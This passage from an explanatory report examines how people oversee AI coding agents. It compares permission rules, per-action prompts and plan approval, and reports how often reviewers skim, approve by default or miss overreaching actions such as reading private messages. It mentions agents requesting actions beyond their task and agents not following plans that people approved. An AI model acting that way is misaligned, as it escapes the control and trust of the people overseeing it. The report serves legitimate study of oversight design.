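The rules removed about 40% of the prompts but saved only 13 seconds on average, partly because people needed time to write the rules. This saving could also be due to chance. The rules might save more time over a longer period, since people write them only once.

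People who had written rules also approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about, 67% compared with 40% for people asked to approve each action. The difference appeared for all seven actions. For example, 74% let the agent read private messages, compared with 35%. Part of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for private information were not asked that question. The whole study took about 11 minutes on average, so it can't show how the designs compare after a day of work.

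A firm rule would sometimes have helped. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the task. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". They had to choose before they knew what the agent would request, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests that the software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm them.

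Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, although they blocked different amounts of overreach. A company that surveys its reviewers about how in control they feel could therefore miss a loss of protection.

### How practitioners describe their own checking

Learning rules from past approvals is also risky, because people may approve out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

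Reviewers' attention varied with the request. About three quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Deadlines also made people less careful. One person with three hours to deliver something said they only tested whether the generated code worked, without reading it. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

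More information did not always help these people. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much text, but 58% wanted permanent records of what the agent had done. A person can search such a record when something goes wrong without reading all of it during the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important parts easier to find and showing in each prompt whether the action can be undone.

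The study relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. It recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online groups, and these volunteers may have stronger views on permissions than most users. Someone who says they read carefully may also be mistaken, especially about prompts that show a command but not its effect.

### Plans and whole code changes

A reviewer can also spend the same time on fewer, larger items. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of security designs, describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision on a plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan at the start and of the finished code change at the end.

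Anthropic found that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of prompts for single actions and 39% of plans. Most single actions are harmless and deserve approval, so the low refusal rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Still, a gap this large suggests that they read plans more closely. Users see a plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change course, and the plan is written in terms of what they want to achieve.

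The gap does not show that people catch more dangerous steps in plans. A plan contains many steps, and the user may object to any of them. If people had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject a plan of k steps with a probability of

1 − 0.97ᵏ.

For 16 steps, this is 39%, so the same low level of scrutiny could produce both figures. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. To compare catch rates, researchers would have to put known dangerous steps into plans, as Anthropic did with single commands. The agent also may not follow the plan a person approves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan.

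A reviewer of finished code has to judge even more in one decision. Software teams usually collect related changes into a pull request, which a colleague reads before the code joins the main project. The larger the pull request, the less closely a reviewer can read it in a given time. In half an hour, a reviewer can spend nine seconds on each line of a 200-line change, but less than one second if the change has 2,000 lines. Splitting the large change into ten gives the reviewer smaller units to understand, but the total reading stays the same and a problem that spans two parts becomes harder to see.

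Agents add to reviewers' work. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. If the requests are as long as before and reviewers have no extra time, each request gets a fifth less attention. Some of the effort that people save on prompts therefore goes into review at the end of the task, after the agent has acted.

Some evidence suggests that such changes get less scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others, who found that pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster and drew fewer comments than those written by people alone. Reviewers may have been less thorough, or the changes may have been simpler and needed less discussion. The comparison does not separate the effect of a change's size from that of its author, so a team can't use it to determine how large a pull request can get before reviewers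 start to miss more faults.
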